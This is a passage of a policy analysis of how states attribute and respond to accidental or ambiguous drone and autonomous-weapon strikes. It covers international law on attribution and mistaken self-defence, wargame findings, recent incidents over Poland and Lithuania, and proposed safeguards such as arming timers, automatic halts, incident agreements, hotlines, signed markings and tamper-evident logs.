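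A state that claims an accident can admit that the drone was its own and dispute only the intent. Say Poland is 95 per cent sure that Russia launched a drone that hit a railway, and 70 per cent sure that, if Russia did launch it, it meant to hit the railway. The probability of a deliberate Russian attack is then 0.95 × 0.7, or about 67 per cent. That is below an 80 per cent threshold for striking back, even though Poland is almost certain the drone was Russian.

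The excuse that an incident was an accident should become less convincing with repetition, but only where real accidents are rare. If accidents happen independently and about once a year, the chance of three or more in a single month is roughly 1 in 11,000. If they average three a month, the chance is about 58 per cent. So many drones strayed across NATO's eastern border in 2026 that a few deliberate ones would have been hard to detect by counting. Real accidents can also cluster, since one night of heavy jamming may divert several drones.

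Sometimes the victim assumes an accident without being told of one. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges for more than a year while the Iranians suspected faulty parts, incompetent engineers or sabotage by their own people. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (Liivoja and Väljataga, 2021) describes Stuxnet as autonomous because it needed no further instructions once it was inside the plant's computers.

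Tusk's warning that Russia might pass off attacks as accidents made that excuse less useful to Russia. But allies who remember the warning may also be slower to believe Russia when an accident is real, which would make the accident more dangerous.

### When is an attack a state's own act?

A state is legally responsible for a harmful act if the act counts as its own and breaches one of its obligations. The standard guide to state responsibility is a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Courts treat many of the articles as statements of existing law, although they are not a treaty.

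Under Article 4, the acts of a state's organs, including its armed forces, are acts of the state. Article 5 extends this to bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a company authorised to run a port's air defences. Under Article 8, private people's acts count as the state's if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Soldiers who break the rules on duty still act for their state, so India could not have escaped responsibility for the BrahMos launch by pointing out that its crew had ignored procedures.

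Article 8 causes the most disputes. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice considered abuses by the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The United States had paid, trained and equipped them and helped select their targets. The Court held that even this support did not make the abuses acts of the United States, because Nicaragua had not proved that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they occurred. The United States was still responsible for its own acts, such as arming the rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours. In 1999 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test of "overall control", but in 2007 the International Court of Justice declined to use it for state responsibility.

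This matters for drones that pass through several hands. A victim state that traces a drone to an Iranian factory and then to the Houthis has not yet shown that the attack was Iran's. The Court in *Nicaragua* also held that supplying weapons to rebels is not in itself an armed attack. In the Leipzig case, a GRU officer's order to attack the aircraft would make the attack Russia's under Article 8. If the officer had instead supplied explosives and left the plan to others, Russia would clearly be responsible for the supply but perhaps not for the attack.

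A state can also be liable for what it knowingly allows on its territory. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the Court held Albania responsible for mines that damaged two British warships, without establishing who had laid them, because Albania must have known they were there. A government that knowingly lets saboteurs launch drones from its soil could be liable on the same principle, but that alone would not entitle the victim to bomb the country.

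### Does autonomy release the state?

A state is responsible for an attack even if its weapon chose the target. Pacholska (2022) argues in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* that this responsibility arises through the commander who authorised the weapon's use. The commander belongs to the armed forces, so Article 4 applies as it would if the commander had ordered shelling. In 2019 the UN expert group on autonomous weapons agreed that people cannot transfer accountability to machines.

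Scholars disagree more about hypothetical weapons that could rewrite their own rules. A few have argued that a state without direct and effective control of such a weapon would not be responsible for what the weapon did. Pacholska instead proposes treating the weapon much like a state organ. If the analogy holds, a weapon that departed from its programming would resemble a soldier who disobeyed orders, and the state would still be responsible. Under the first view, a government could avoid responsibility by giving up control, which is a good reason to reject that view.

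Even if an attack is attributable to the state, it may not breach the law if it was a mistake. Pacholska imagines an automatic gun guarding a military base at night. Villagers fleeing an attack run towards the base carrying machetes, the system identifies them as a threat, and they do not heed the warnings. Some scholars think firing on them violates the ban on attacking civilians, regardless of what anyone believed. Others think an honest and reasonable mistake is not a violation, and Pacholska finds modest support for this view, including a 2005 ruling by the Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, also treat the question as unsettled and expect the unpredictability of autonomous weapons to make it harder to resolve.

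A state whose drone goes astray might plead *force majeure*, an unforeseen event or irresistible force that makes it impossible to comply with the law. The Commission's commentary gives the example of bad weather that drives a state's aircraft into another country. Russian spoofing might have given Ukraine this defence for the first drones that reached the Baltic states. The defence is much weaker for later drones, because a state that knowingly accepts a risk cannot plead *force majeure*.

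### What the Oil Platforms judgment required

The most useful case on proof began in the Persian Gulf during the Iran–Iraq war. On 16 October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag. Three days later American forces attacked Iranian oil platforms. In April 1988 a mine badly damaged the American frigate *Samuel B. Roberts*, and the United States attacked more platforms. It claimed self-defence both times, and Iran sued.

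In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the International Court of Justice held that the United States had to prove that Iran was behind the attacks and had failed to do so. The United States had offered satellite images and witness testimony to show that Iran had fired the missile from Iraqi territory it occupied. To show that Iran had laid the mine, it cited other mines in the same area with serial numbers matching those of mines on an Iranian ship. The judges called the mine evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", since Iraq was laying mines too. Iran won no compensation, because the Court found that the American attacks had not breached the commercial treaty under which it had sued.

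A matching serial number on a drone would have the same weakness if anyone else could have captured the drone or been given it. The Court never stated a standard of proof, so it is unclear how much evidence would have been enough, and Judge Rosalyn Higgins criticised the Court for this omission. The threshold of 80 per cent therefore has no legal status, and a government could exceed it and still lose in court. The judgment came 16 years after the first attack, while a government may have to decide within hours whether to strike back.

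### Can an unintended strike be an armed attack?

Article 51 of the United Nations Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself if an armed attack occurs. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice limited "armed attack" to the gravest uses of force and excluded a "mere frontier incident". The United States has long taken the broader view that any unlawful use of force may justify self-defence. But even the Court accepted in *Oil Platforms* that the mining of a single warship might qualify as an armed attack.

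Lawyers disagree about whether the attacker must have intended a strike for it to count as an armed attack. Those who think so can cite *Nicaragua*, where the Court said it knew too little about the circumstances and possible motives of some border incursions to call them armed attacks. They can also cite *Oil Platforms*, where the Court observed that a missile fired from more than 100 km away could not have been aimed at the *Sea Isle City* in particular, only programmed to hit something in Kuwaiti waters.

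If an armed attack had to have a specific target, many strikes by autonomous weapons would not qualify, because nobody picks the particular ship or lorry. A state could then improve its legal position by aiming less carefully, which can hardly be right. The judges may have meant only that the missile was not an attack on the United States, whoever else it was meant to harm. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts considered intent irrelevant and looked only at an operation's scale and effects.

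The dispute matters less than it seems, because self-defence must also be necessary. The law allows force to stop or repel an attack but not to punish one that is over. If a drone has malfunctioned and no other is coming, retaliation would therefore be unlawful on either view. A state may, however, shoot down an armed drone approaching a city without first finding out who sent it or why. The hard case is a series of strikes that the other side calls separate accidents, because the victim has to judge whether another is coming.

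### Is a mistaken response excused?

A state may be deceived into striking an innocent one, or may respond to an attack that never took place. International law offers little excuse for either mistake. In *Oil Platforms*, the International Court of Justice called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective" and left governments no margin of discretion. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility list six circumstances that can excuse an otherwise unlawful act, and mistake is not among them. According to the commentary, a state that takes even peaceful countermeasures, such as suspending a treaty, does so at its own risk if it turns out to be wrong. It would be strange for the law to treat the mistaken use of force more leniently.

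The argument for excusing a reasonable mistake is that a government can act only on what it knows at the time. In many countries, criminal courts acquit a person who reasonably but wrongly believed they were under attack. A rule that ignored reasonable belief might also favour attackers who hide well. But criminal courts decide whether an individual deserves punishment, whereas state responsibility is largely about who pays for the damage. It seems fairer for the state that made the mistake to pay than for its innocent victim to.

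Another problem with calling a mistaken response lawful is that the innocent state would have to accept the bombing, because no state has a right of self-defence against lawful self-defence. A compromise is to excuse the mistake without justifying the strike. The innocent state could then defend itself and claim compensation, but other governments would not treat the mistaken state as an aggressor. No international court has settled the question.

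Automatic retaliation would make even the compromise difficult to apply. If a machine returns fire at the wrong country, no official has formed a belief about who attacked, so a court has no belief to assess and could ask only whether it was reasonable to switch the machine on.

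## How have leaders reacted to accidents and unclear attacks?

Governments that lose a drone, or find somebody else's on their territory, have mostly protested, investigated and strengthened their air defences, and have seldom retaliated with force. Experiments suggest that restraint is easier when the lost aircraft had nobody on board. But most of those experiments are about losing a drone, whereas an autonomous weapon that goes astray may also kill people.

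### Drones and crewed aircraft in experiments

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after an imaginary country shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three read that it was crewed and that all four people on board had died.

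All three teams in the crewed group recommended a military strike, and none of the four drone teams did. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one participant said. Seven teams is a very small sample, but luck is an unlikely explanation. If three of the teams would have recommended a strike whatever they read, the chance that all three would be in the crewed group was 1 in 35. The drone teams still worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks, and one threatened force if the enemy fired again.

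Lin-Greenberg then gave a similar scenario to 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. They favoured stronger responses after the loss of a crewed aircraft, even if the pilot had survived.

The Center for a New American Security ran an earlier survey in 2016 that also asked about the steps before the loss. Its *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* gives these results for 259 Americans, half of whom read about drones and half about crewed aircraft.

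| Action in a territorial dispute | Approval, drone | Approval, crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Send our aircraft into the disputed area | 52% | About 42% |
| Shoot down the other side's aircraft there | 72% | 45% |
| After losing ours, shoot down their next military aircraft | 23% | 64% |

A separate group of 656 experts answered the last question much as the American public did. The 263 Indian respondents were much more willing to escalate over a drone, and the difference between their responses to drones and crewed aircraft was not statistically significant. The restraint in the wargames may therefore be partly specific to Americans.

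In all these studies, the victim loses a drone. When a drone is used to kill people, its lack of a crew makes little difference to the country attacked. On 28 January 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. Militias backed by Iran had attacked American forces in the region more than 150 times since October 2023 without killing a soldier, and the United States had responded to only some of the attacks. After the deaths at Tower 22, it struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, but did not strike Iran itself. Anger also tends to make people more certain about who is to blame, even when the evidence is thin, so deaths may make leaders more likely both to misread an attack and to retaliate.

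### An experiment with a misfiring AI weapon

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a wargame that included an accident with an autonomous weapon. In the game, 214 national security experts, divided into 48 teams, advised the American president during a crisis near Taiwan. The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. They then learned that the president had used it and that it had misfired, killing members of China's maritime militia. Some teams faced a China that wanted to escalate, and others faced one that wanted to preserve the status quo.

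China's attitude affected what the teams chose to do next. The information they had read about the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training had no measurable effect on their earlier recommendations, but there were too few teams to rule out a modest one. All the players were on the side that had caused the accident, so the experiment cannot show whether the victims would have believed it was an accident, or how they would have responded if they had.

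No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to test this, though recent studies cover related questions. Samotin (2026) studied whether military personnel rely too much on AI recommendations. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a survey in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about targeting risks affected support for these weapons similarly in all four countries. People may dislike a weapon that misidentifies targets and still want revenge when a foreign one does so, or they may accept a malfunction as an excuse more readily when a machine carried out the attack than when a soldier did. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

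### The Global Hawk and the Reaper

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth about $130 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone had entered Iranian airspace, which the United States denied. President Trump approved strikes on three Iranian sites and then cancelled them, by his account ten minutes before they were due. He said a general had told him that about 150 people would die, which he considered out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead.

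The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) concludes that the US and Iran avoided war in 2019 because the American aircraft Iran shot down was a drone. Trump similarly told reporters that a crew would have made "a big, big difference". He also suggested that an Iranian officer might have fired by mistake, which gave him another reason to hold back. But he already knew that nobody had been on board when he approved strikes in response. If his account is right, he called them off because of the number of Iranians who would die, so the case is weak evidence that drones make restraint easier.

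The second American loss carried less risk of war. On 14 March 2023 two Russian fighters intercepted an MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea. According to the Pentagon, they harassed it for more than half an hour, dumping fuel on it and flying across its path, until one of them hit its propeller. The operators brought it down in the sea. Russia denied any contact. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, said the harassment was deliberate but he was not sure the collision was. The two countries' defence ministers spoke by telephone the day after the collision, and the United States published the drone's video. American drones kept flying over the Black Sea, though CNN reported that they stayed further from Crimea.

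Two Turkish shootdowns in 2015 allow a closer comparison between drones and crewed aircraft. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later, Turkey shot down a Russian jet with two men on board. Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria, as Lin-Greenberg recounts, but did not attack Turkey.

Governments have also held back after attacks on crewed aircraft. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane and killed 31 people. The United States sent a large naval force but did not strike. In September 2022 a Russian fighter fired a missile towards a British surveillance aircraft carrying up to 30 people over the Black Sea. Russia called it a technical malfunction, and Britain could publicly accept that explanation because no one had been killed. The BBC later reported, citing Western sources, that the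 pilot had misunderstood an ambiguous order, believed he had permission to fire, and missed.

### Poland, September 2025

On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland during an attack on Ukraine, and NATO fighter jets shot some of them down, according to the Greek site Liberal. This was the first time in the war that NATO aircraft had destroyed Russian drones over the alliance's territory.

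Poland's government called the drone incursion deliberate. Russia's defence ministry said it had not planned to hit anything in Poland and offered to discuss the matter. Belarus said that jamming had sent the drones off course and that it had warned Poland they were coming. Poland's chief of staff confirmed the warning. Trump said the incursion might have been a mistake, but Prime Minister Tusk publicly rejected this.

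The number of drones that entered Poland is the best argument that Russia sent them there deliberately, but a single patch of jamming or an error in a shared route could have diverted many of them at once. Ukraine counted more than 400 drones in the attack that night, so about 5 per cent of them reached Poland. Many of those that investigators recovered were cheap foam decoys without warheads. Russia might well choose decoys to test Polish defences, but it was also sending large numbers of them against Ukraine. On the public evidence, a deliberate probe seems more likely than an accident, but not by enough to justify a strike on Russia.

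NATO's response did not depend on knowing whether the incursion was intentional. Its secretary general, Mark Rutte, called it reckless either way. Poland requested consultations under Article 4 of NATO's treaty, which any member can do when it feels threatened, but did not invoke Article 5, the promise of collective defence. Within days the alliance had sent more aircraft and air defences to its eastern members. These measures would do little harm if the incursion turned out to have been a mistake.

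Defending against drones can also cause accidents. The worst damage in Poland that night was to a house in the village of Wyryki. Officials first blamed a drone, but the newspaper *Rzeczpospolita* reported that a missile from a Polish F-16 had malfunctioned and hit the house.

Two weeks later, Lithuania's parliament authorised the country's forces to shoot down any drone that broke its airspace rules, with 117 of 141 members voting in favour. The forces had previously been allowed to fire only at drones that were armed or directly threatened important sites. They can now act sooner, but they will also know less about what they are shooting at.

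### Lithuania and Poland in autumn 2026

Shortly after midnight on 15 September 2026, Italian jets on a NATO patrol shot down a drone near the village of Pratkūnai. It was the first drone shot down over Lithuania, according to Meduza's *NATO fighter jets shoot down drone over Lithuania for the first time* (2026). WXXI News' *NATO jets shoot down a drone in Lithuanian airspace* (2026) reports that the drone had probably come from Belarus and had flown along the edges of populated areas for about half an hour. The commander of Lithuania's air force said it was "likely" carrying explosives.

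Nerozzi (2026), in *Russian hybrid attacks ramp up across Europe*, called the downed drone Russian the same day, but Lithuanian officials said they had not yet determined its origin. Explosives don't show that a drone is Russian, because stray Ukrainian drones can carry them too. Shooting the drone down may have prevented deaths that would have made it harder to wait to learn where it came from.

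On 11 November NATO jets followed another drone over Lithuania. They held fire near the city of Kaunas because the drone was over an urban area, then tried twice to shoot it down and failed, according to Daily Baltic's *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026). Searchers later found pieces of a missile that had missed. A Lithuanian officer thought the drone might have strayed during a Ukrainian attack on Russia.

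The most serious recent incident came on 20 November, when three Russian weapons fell in eastern Poland. The Vanguard USA's *NATO Council Meets on Russian Missiles That Hit Poland* (2026) reports that the pilot of a Swedish Gripen fighter had permission to shoot at one of them but did not, because he could not confirm what it was in bad weather. One landed about 35 km from an exercise involving thousands of European troops. Ion's *O nouă incursiune rusească în spațiul aerian al NATO* ("A new Russian incursion into NATO airspace", 2026) reports that prosecutors soon identified all three as Kh-101 cruise missiles. Nobody was hurt.

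Tusk called the incident a provocation, and NATO promised Poland a radar surveillance aircraft. Poland also asked its allies to shoot down Russian missiles over Ukraine if they were heading for NATO territory, UNIAN reported, citing Bloomberg. Poland's defence ministry said that NATO had rejected this. On 24 November the Polish military received permission to destroy a Russian drone. It again held fire, citing the danger to civilians, after the drone had turned back towards Ukraine. Three days later a drone of unknown origin briefly crossed into Latvia. *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* (Cole, 2026) reports that Latvia sent up an interceptor drone, which returned without identifying the first drone.

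### Calmer responses, but more incidents

These cases suggest that uncrewed aircraft and doubt about intent make it easier for leaders to hold back. They also suggest that governments send drones where they would not risk a pilot, so there are more incidents, each of which could go wrong. *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's summary of a talk by Lin-Greenberg, reports that he accepts both points and expects drones to cause more frequent but generally less intense confrontations.

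The survey by the Center for a New American Security can illustrate how the two effects compare, if each approval rate is treated as the chance that a government takes that step. For drones, the chance that a single opportunity to send an aircraft ends with one being shot down in reply is 0.52 × 0.72 × 0.23, or about 8.6 per cent. For crewed aircraft it is 0.42 × 0.45 × 0.64, or about 12.1 per cent. Drones are safer each time, but the advantage disappears if they create more than about 1.4 times as many opportunities, and cheap drones could easily create far more than that. However, approval in a survey is not a probability of action, and shooting down another drone falls far short of war.

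The number of incidents seems to be rising. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Escalates Border Strikes as More Drones Enter NATO Airspace* reports that both incursions into Europe and Russian strikes along Ukraine's western borders increased in 2026. UNITED24 Media is a Ukrainian state outlet and has an interest in alarming NATO, but the incidents in Lithuania and Poland fit its account.

Leaders may also become less restrained as incidents recur. Lin-Greenberg concedes that repeated attacks on drones could provoke stronger responses, and Poland's request to fire over Ukraine suggests that repeated incursions can do the same. The second reading therefore becomes more convincing than the first only after a long series of incidents.

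### The absence of an accidental war

None of these incidents led to a war between the countries involved, but such a record is weak evidence of how likely a rare event is. Suppose there have been 200 comparable incidents between Russia and NATO, all without a war. By the 3/*n* rule that testers use for weapons, the chance of war per incident could still be as high as 1.5 per cent. At that rate, another 50 incidents would bring a 53 per cent chance of at least one war. The record is also consistent with a chance close to zero. There are good reasons to think the true figure is far below 1.5 per cent, but they come from knowing how leaders made their decisions, not from the count. The incidents are also not really independent, because many of them involved the same few leaders under the same policies.

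No proxy conflict in the Cold War grew into a war between the superpowers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) attributes this to successful, and sometimes barely successful, management of a risk that stayed high. The superpowers could talk to each other, had hours to decide and recognised each other's nuclear red lines. If faster weapons shorten the time to decide, the Cold War record becomes a worse guide to future crises. The record may also mislead because, if a nuclear crisis had ended in a large war, few people might be left to study it. The surviving record would therefore look peaceful even if luck had played a large part.

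An accident can also contribute to a war that looks deliberate. In February 1898 the American battleship *Maine* exploded in Havana harbour, killing more than 250 men. A naval inquiry blamed a mine, many Americans blamed Spain, and the two countries were at war by late April. In 1976 a study led by Admiral Hyman Rickover concluded that a coal fire inside the ship had probably caused the explosion. The United States had other reasons to fight, so historians disagree about how much the explosion mattered. But the government had two months to investigate, far longer than it would have in a missile crisis, and probably still got the cause wrong.

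Most of the recent cases involved governments that did not want to fight each other and were not expecting an imminent attack. India's accidental launch of a BrahMos missile into Pakistan also happened at a quiet time. The events of 27 October 1962 are a closer guide to a nuclear crisis. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 without Moscow's authorisation and killed its pilot. President Kennedy did not retaliate, but he said the United States should destroy the missile sites if more aircraft came under fire, so a second mistake might have led to an American attack.

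In May 2025, after Indian strikes on Pakistan, the two nuclear-armed countries launched large numbers of drones at each other. Within days they were firing missiles at each other's air bases, before agreeing to a ceasefire on 10 May. Drones did not cause the conflict, but using them did not prevent it from escalating.

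## What could lower the risk?

If there were 50 incidents a year, and victims misread one in ten and answered one in ten of those with force, there would be an average of one mistaken retaliation every two years. Halving all three figures would cut the rate to an eighth, or one every 16 years, so several modest remedies could together reduce the risk substantially. Better testing and limits on weapons would reduce the number of incidents. Hotlines, markings and shared investigations would make victims less likely to misread an incident, or give them a reason to wait before retaliating.

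### Testing standards and limits on targets

A government that expects its rival to test a weapon properly has less reason to skip its own tests. Shared standards could encourage that expectation. States might agree on how many trials a weapon needs, what weather and jamming to test it in, and when to repeat the trials. A December 2025 draft by the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems called for realistic simulations and a new legal review after any change that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or attacks targets.

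No government will show a rival its weapons' test results, because they reveal weaknesses, but it can share its testing methods. There is a precedent for sharing safety measures. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, publicly described the locks that the United States was fitting to nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised use, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would fit similar locks. A rival has reason to copy a method that stops its weapons killing its own soldiers. But a government that knows how to test a weapon may still skip the tests to field it sooner, so sharing methods would prevent more accidents caused by ignorance than accidents caused by haste.

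States could also restrict what the weapons may attack. The ICRC (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people directly, and limiting the rest to attacking objects that are military "by nature", such as battle tanks and missile launchers. A fuel tank becomes a lawful target only because of how an army uses it or where it stands, which software can seldom judge. The rule would have forbidden the Zaporizhzhia strike if the drone was looking for propane tanks. It would also reduce the danger from drones that stray across a border, since a drone that searches only for missile launchers will find few of them in a neighbouring country at peace.

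The main objection to such a rule is that a state that obeys it may lose to one that doesn't. But the rule would restrict an army less than it seems to, because the army could still attack a refinery, for example, by sending a drone to coordinates that a person had chosen.

Companies can impose limits too. Hiebert reports in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that OpenAI's national security chief defended the company's Pentagon contract by saying that the military can use its models only through the cloud, which keeps them out of weapons and sensors. This limit doesn't cover the small recognition programs that cheap drones carry, and a model in a data centre can still suggest targets.

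### Human approval, time limits and automatic halts

If a person had to approve every shot, missile defences would often fire too late. A government could instead require approval only for targets whose loss might start or widen a war, such as crewed ships, early-warning radars, nuclear command posts and anything in a country that is not fighting. An enemy could protect those targets by jamming the link between the weapon and its operator, because the weapon could not attack them without approval. Most armies could probably accept this limitation, since they would rarely want a machine to decide to attack such targets.

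Spoofing can give a drone a false position and so defeat a limit on where it operates, but it does not defeat a limit on how long the drone can operate. A drone that flies at 100 km an hour and carries fuel for half an hour cannot get more than about 50 km from its launch site in still air, whatever position it calculates.

A fuel limit is less useful for long-range drones, which may pass other countries on the way to their targets. But their makers could add a timer that keeps the warhead unarmed for most of the flight. Suppose a drone needs five hours to reach a port 1,000 km away, and its warhead arms after four and a half. If the drone comes down in the first 900 km, the warhead will not explode. Such a timer might have spared the Latvian fuel depot at Rēzekne, if the drones were on their way to the Russian port of Ust-Luga, more than 300 km further north. It would not have helped at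 the Auvere power station, which is less than 50 km from Ust-Luga. The timer could also make an attack fail, since a tailwind of more than about 22 km an hour would bring the drone in this example to its target before the warhead armed.

An automatic halt would limit a fight between swarms. Suppose two swarms have 200 drones each, and the first answers each attack with 1.2 times the force it received, the second with 1.1 times. If neither stops, the first runs out of drones in the fifteenth exchange. If its software makes it pause once it has used 20 drones and wait for an officer's permission to continue, it stops in the seventh. At one second per response, the pause comes only about 14 seconds into the fight, but the army has lost a tenth of its drones instead of all of them.

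If a swarm must halt after a set number of attacks, an enemy could provoke it into using them up and then strike. The army can reduce this danger by keeping the number secret and by counting only attacks on the enemy's own positions, so that the swarm can keep shooting down drones that come at it. The halt works even if only one side has it, whereas the futures exchange in Chicago had to stop every trader at once in 2010.

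### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships regularly harassed each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

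Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in *AI and International Stability* (2021). The table shows how the main rules of the 1972 agreement might apply to these systems.

| Rule of 1972 | Possible rule for autonomous weapons |
|---|---|
| Ships keep well clear of each other to avoid collisions | Software keeps a drone a safe distance from crewed ships and aircraft |
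| Crews do not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships | Drones do not make mock attack runs or lock targeting radars on the other side's forces |
| Ships signal their manoeuvres | Drone boats broadcast that nobody is aboard and how close others may come |
| Navies give three to five days' notice of activities dangerous to shipping | States announce where and when weapons may choose their own targets |
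| Naval attachés exchange information about collisions | The owner promptly says whether it had lost control |
| The two sides meet every year to review incidents | The two sides also discuss repeated software faults |

The agreement seems to have worked fairly well. Sean Lynn-Jones reported in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985) that American officials thought serious incidents had become much rarer since it was signed. During the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, about 150 American and Soviet warships were in the Mediterranean. Soviet crews practised attacks on American carriers, apparently breaking the rules, but the two fleets avoided a clash. It is hard to say how much the agreement contributed, because relations between the two governments were improving at the time and there is no complete public count of incidents. The agreement also could not settle political disputes. In February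 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed as its own.

Neither navy needed inspectors, because the crews could see what the other side's ships were doing. Negotiators could take the same approach to drones by regulating how the drones behave near foreign forces, without requiring countries to reveal the software.

However, a Soviet captain who risked a collision also risked his own crew, while a state that harasses a ship with a cheap drone risks very little and can blame the software. A new agreement would therefore have to hold states responsible for what their drones do, whatever the cause. If one fleet's drones kept malfunctioning near the same aircraft carrier, the other side could ask for an explanation at the annual meetings.

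There is already some need for such rules. In December 2016 a Chinese naval crew took an American underwater drone from the sea off the Philippines while the ship operating it was nearby. The United States called the seizure unlawful. China said it had been protecting other vessels from an unidentified object, and returned the drone five days later. In 2014 both navies had accepted a code for unplanned encounters, but it did not prevent the dispute.

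### Hotlines and advance notice

A hotline is useful only if one side calls and the other answers. Pakistan complained that India did not use the two countries' hotline after accidentally launching a BrahMos missile in 2022. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. An agreement could reduce such failures by requiring duty officers to call within an hour of an incident and to answer at any time, so that first contact would not depend on ministers who are angry or want to look firm.

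A state that calls to say an attack is accidental may lie, as Donald Tusk expects Russia to do about strikes on Poland. A warning is most useful if the other side can check it. When Belarus warned Poland about approaching drones in September 2025, Poland could look for them on radar. A state that has lost control of a weapon could share the weapon's route, its speed and the best way to shoot it down. It would probably not want to share those details if it meant the attack to succeed.

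Advance notice works for tests, exercises and patrols, but not for accidental launches. India and Pakistan have agreed to warn each other before testing ballistic missiles, but the agreement does not cover cruise missiles such as the BrahMos. The warning also has to reach the people watching the radar. In January 1995 Norway notified Russia before launching a research rocket, but the message did not reach the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible missile attack. President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before the Russians established that the rocket was not heading for them.

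### Markings that are hard to forge

A digital marking is much harder to copy than a painted serial number, which anyone can file off or copy onto another drone. The manufacturer puts a chip in each drone that holds a secret number, or key, and the state publishes a matching public key. Investigators send the chip a random message, and the chip signs it with the secret key. They then check the signature with the public key, since nobody can produce a valid signature without the secret one.

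A state that wants to hide its role can still leave the chip out, and a captured drone keeps its original owner's genuine chip. A valid signature therefore proves who first owned the drone but not who launched it, and a missing signature does not identify or rule out any owner. Markings are mainly useful to governments that want others to recognise their drones, for example when patrolling near a rival's coast or after an accident they intend to admit.

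A marking that is part of the material is harder to remove. After a bomb destroyed an airliner over Lockerbie in 1988, governments agreed a treaty in 1991 that requires manufacturers to add a chemical to plastic explosives, including Semtex, so that detectors can find them more easily. The chemical does not identify the buyer. Governments have not agreed on a similar rule for drone parts, and one would be hard to apply because the parts also go into toys and crop sprayers.

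### Records that nobody can rewrite

Tamper-evident logs could help when a captured drone is used in a false-flag attack. If a Ukrainian drone hits Moldova and Ukraine says it lost that drone over Russia a month earlier, Ukraine has to show that it did not write the record of the loss after the attack.

Ukraine could do so by depositing a fingerprint of each record with a neutral country on the day of the loss. The fingerprint is a short code that a standard formula, called a hash function, calculates from the record and a long random number. Nobody can work out the record from the code. If Ukraine later hands over the record and the random number, anyone can repeat the calculation to check that the record hasn't been altered, because changing even one letter would produce a different code. The neutral country would learn only the number of records, which Ukraine could hide by adding dummy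 codes.

The method shows that nobody changed the record afterwards, but the record may have been false from the start. A state planning an attack could report a drone lost and launch it a month later. It would have to choose the drone in advance and hope that nobody tracked or photographed it in the meantime. The log would therefore make a false excuse harder without ruling it out.

Logs inside the weapon could record who approved the launch and which mode was on. Their main weakness is that the explosion may destroy them. A drone could send copies back by radio, but not if it is designed to keep radio silence.

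### A shared database and an international investigator

Investigators can identify a wreck faster if they have others to compare it with. Kallenborn notes that organisations such as Conflict Armament Research already trace the components of captured weapons. A shared database could hold photographs, part numbers and copies of software from many countries' wrecks. Governments would be reluctant to contribute details of their own drones, but they could contribute details of their enemies' drones. This would reveal little about their own weapons, though it may show which drones they have managed to take apart. Keeping the original parts would also be important, so that no member could plant a false match in the database.

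The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is the best model for an international investigator. Its inspectors seal samples, record everyone who handles them and send portions to separate laboratories, so a government that rejects the result has to explain why several laboratories were wrong. In 2018 its members voted to let it name the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria, after Russia blocked the renewal of its earlier joint inquiry with the United Nations. In its first such report, in April 2020, the OPCW blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017.

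A three-year investigation is far too slow for a crisis. The OPCW also investigates chemical weapons, which nearly every country has banned, whereas explosive drones are legal, so governments would have to agree on which attacks an investigator could examine. An investigator might still help. A state planning a false-flag attack would have to expect exposure later, and a victim under pressure to retaliate could tell its voters that an impartial inquiry had begun. The investigator could also publish facts about the weapon within days and address who ordered the attack later. A government could deny the investigator access to the wreck, but that would make its own account less credible.

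### Can anyone verify a limit on software?

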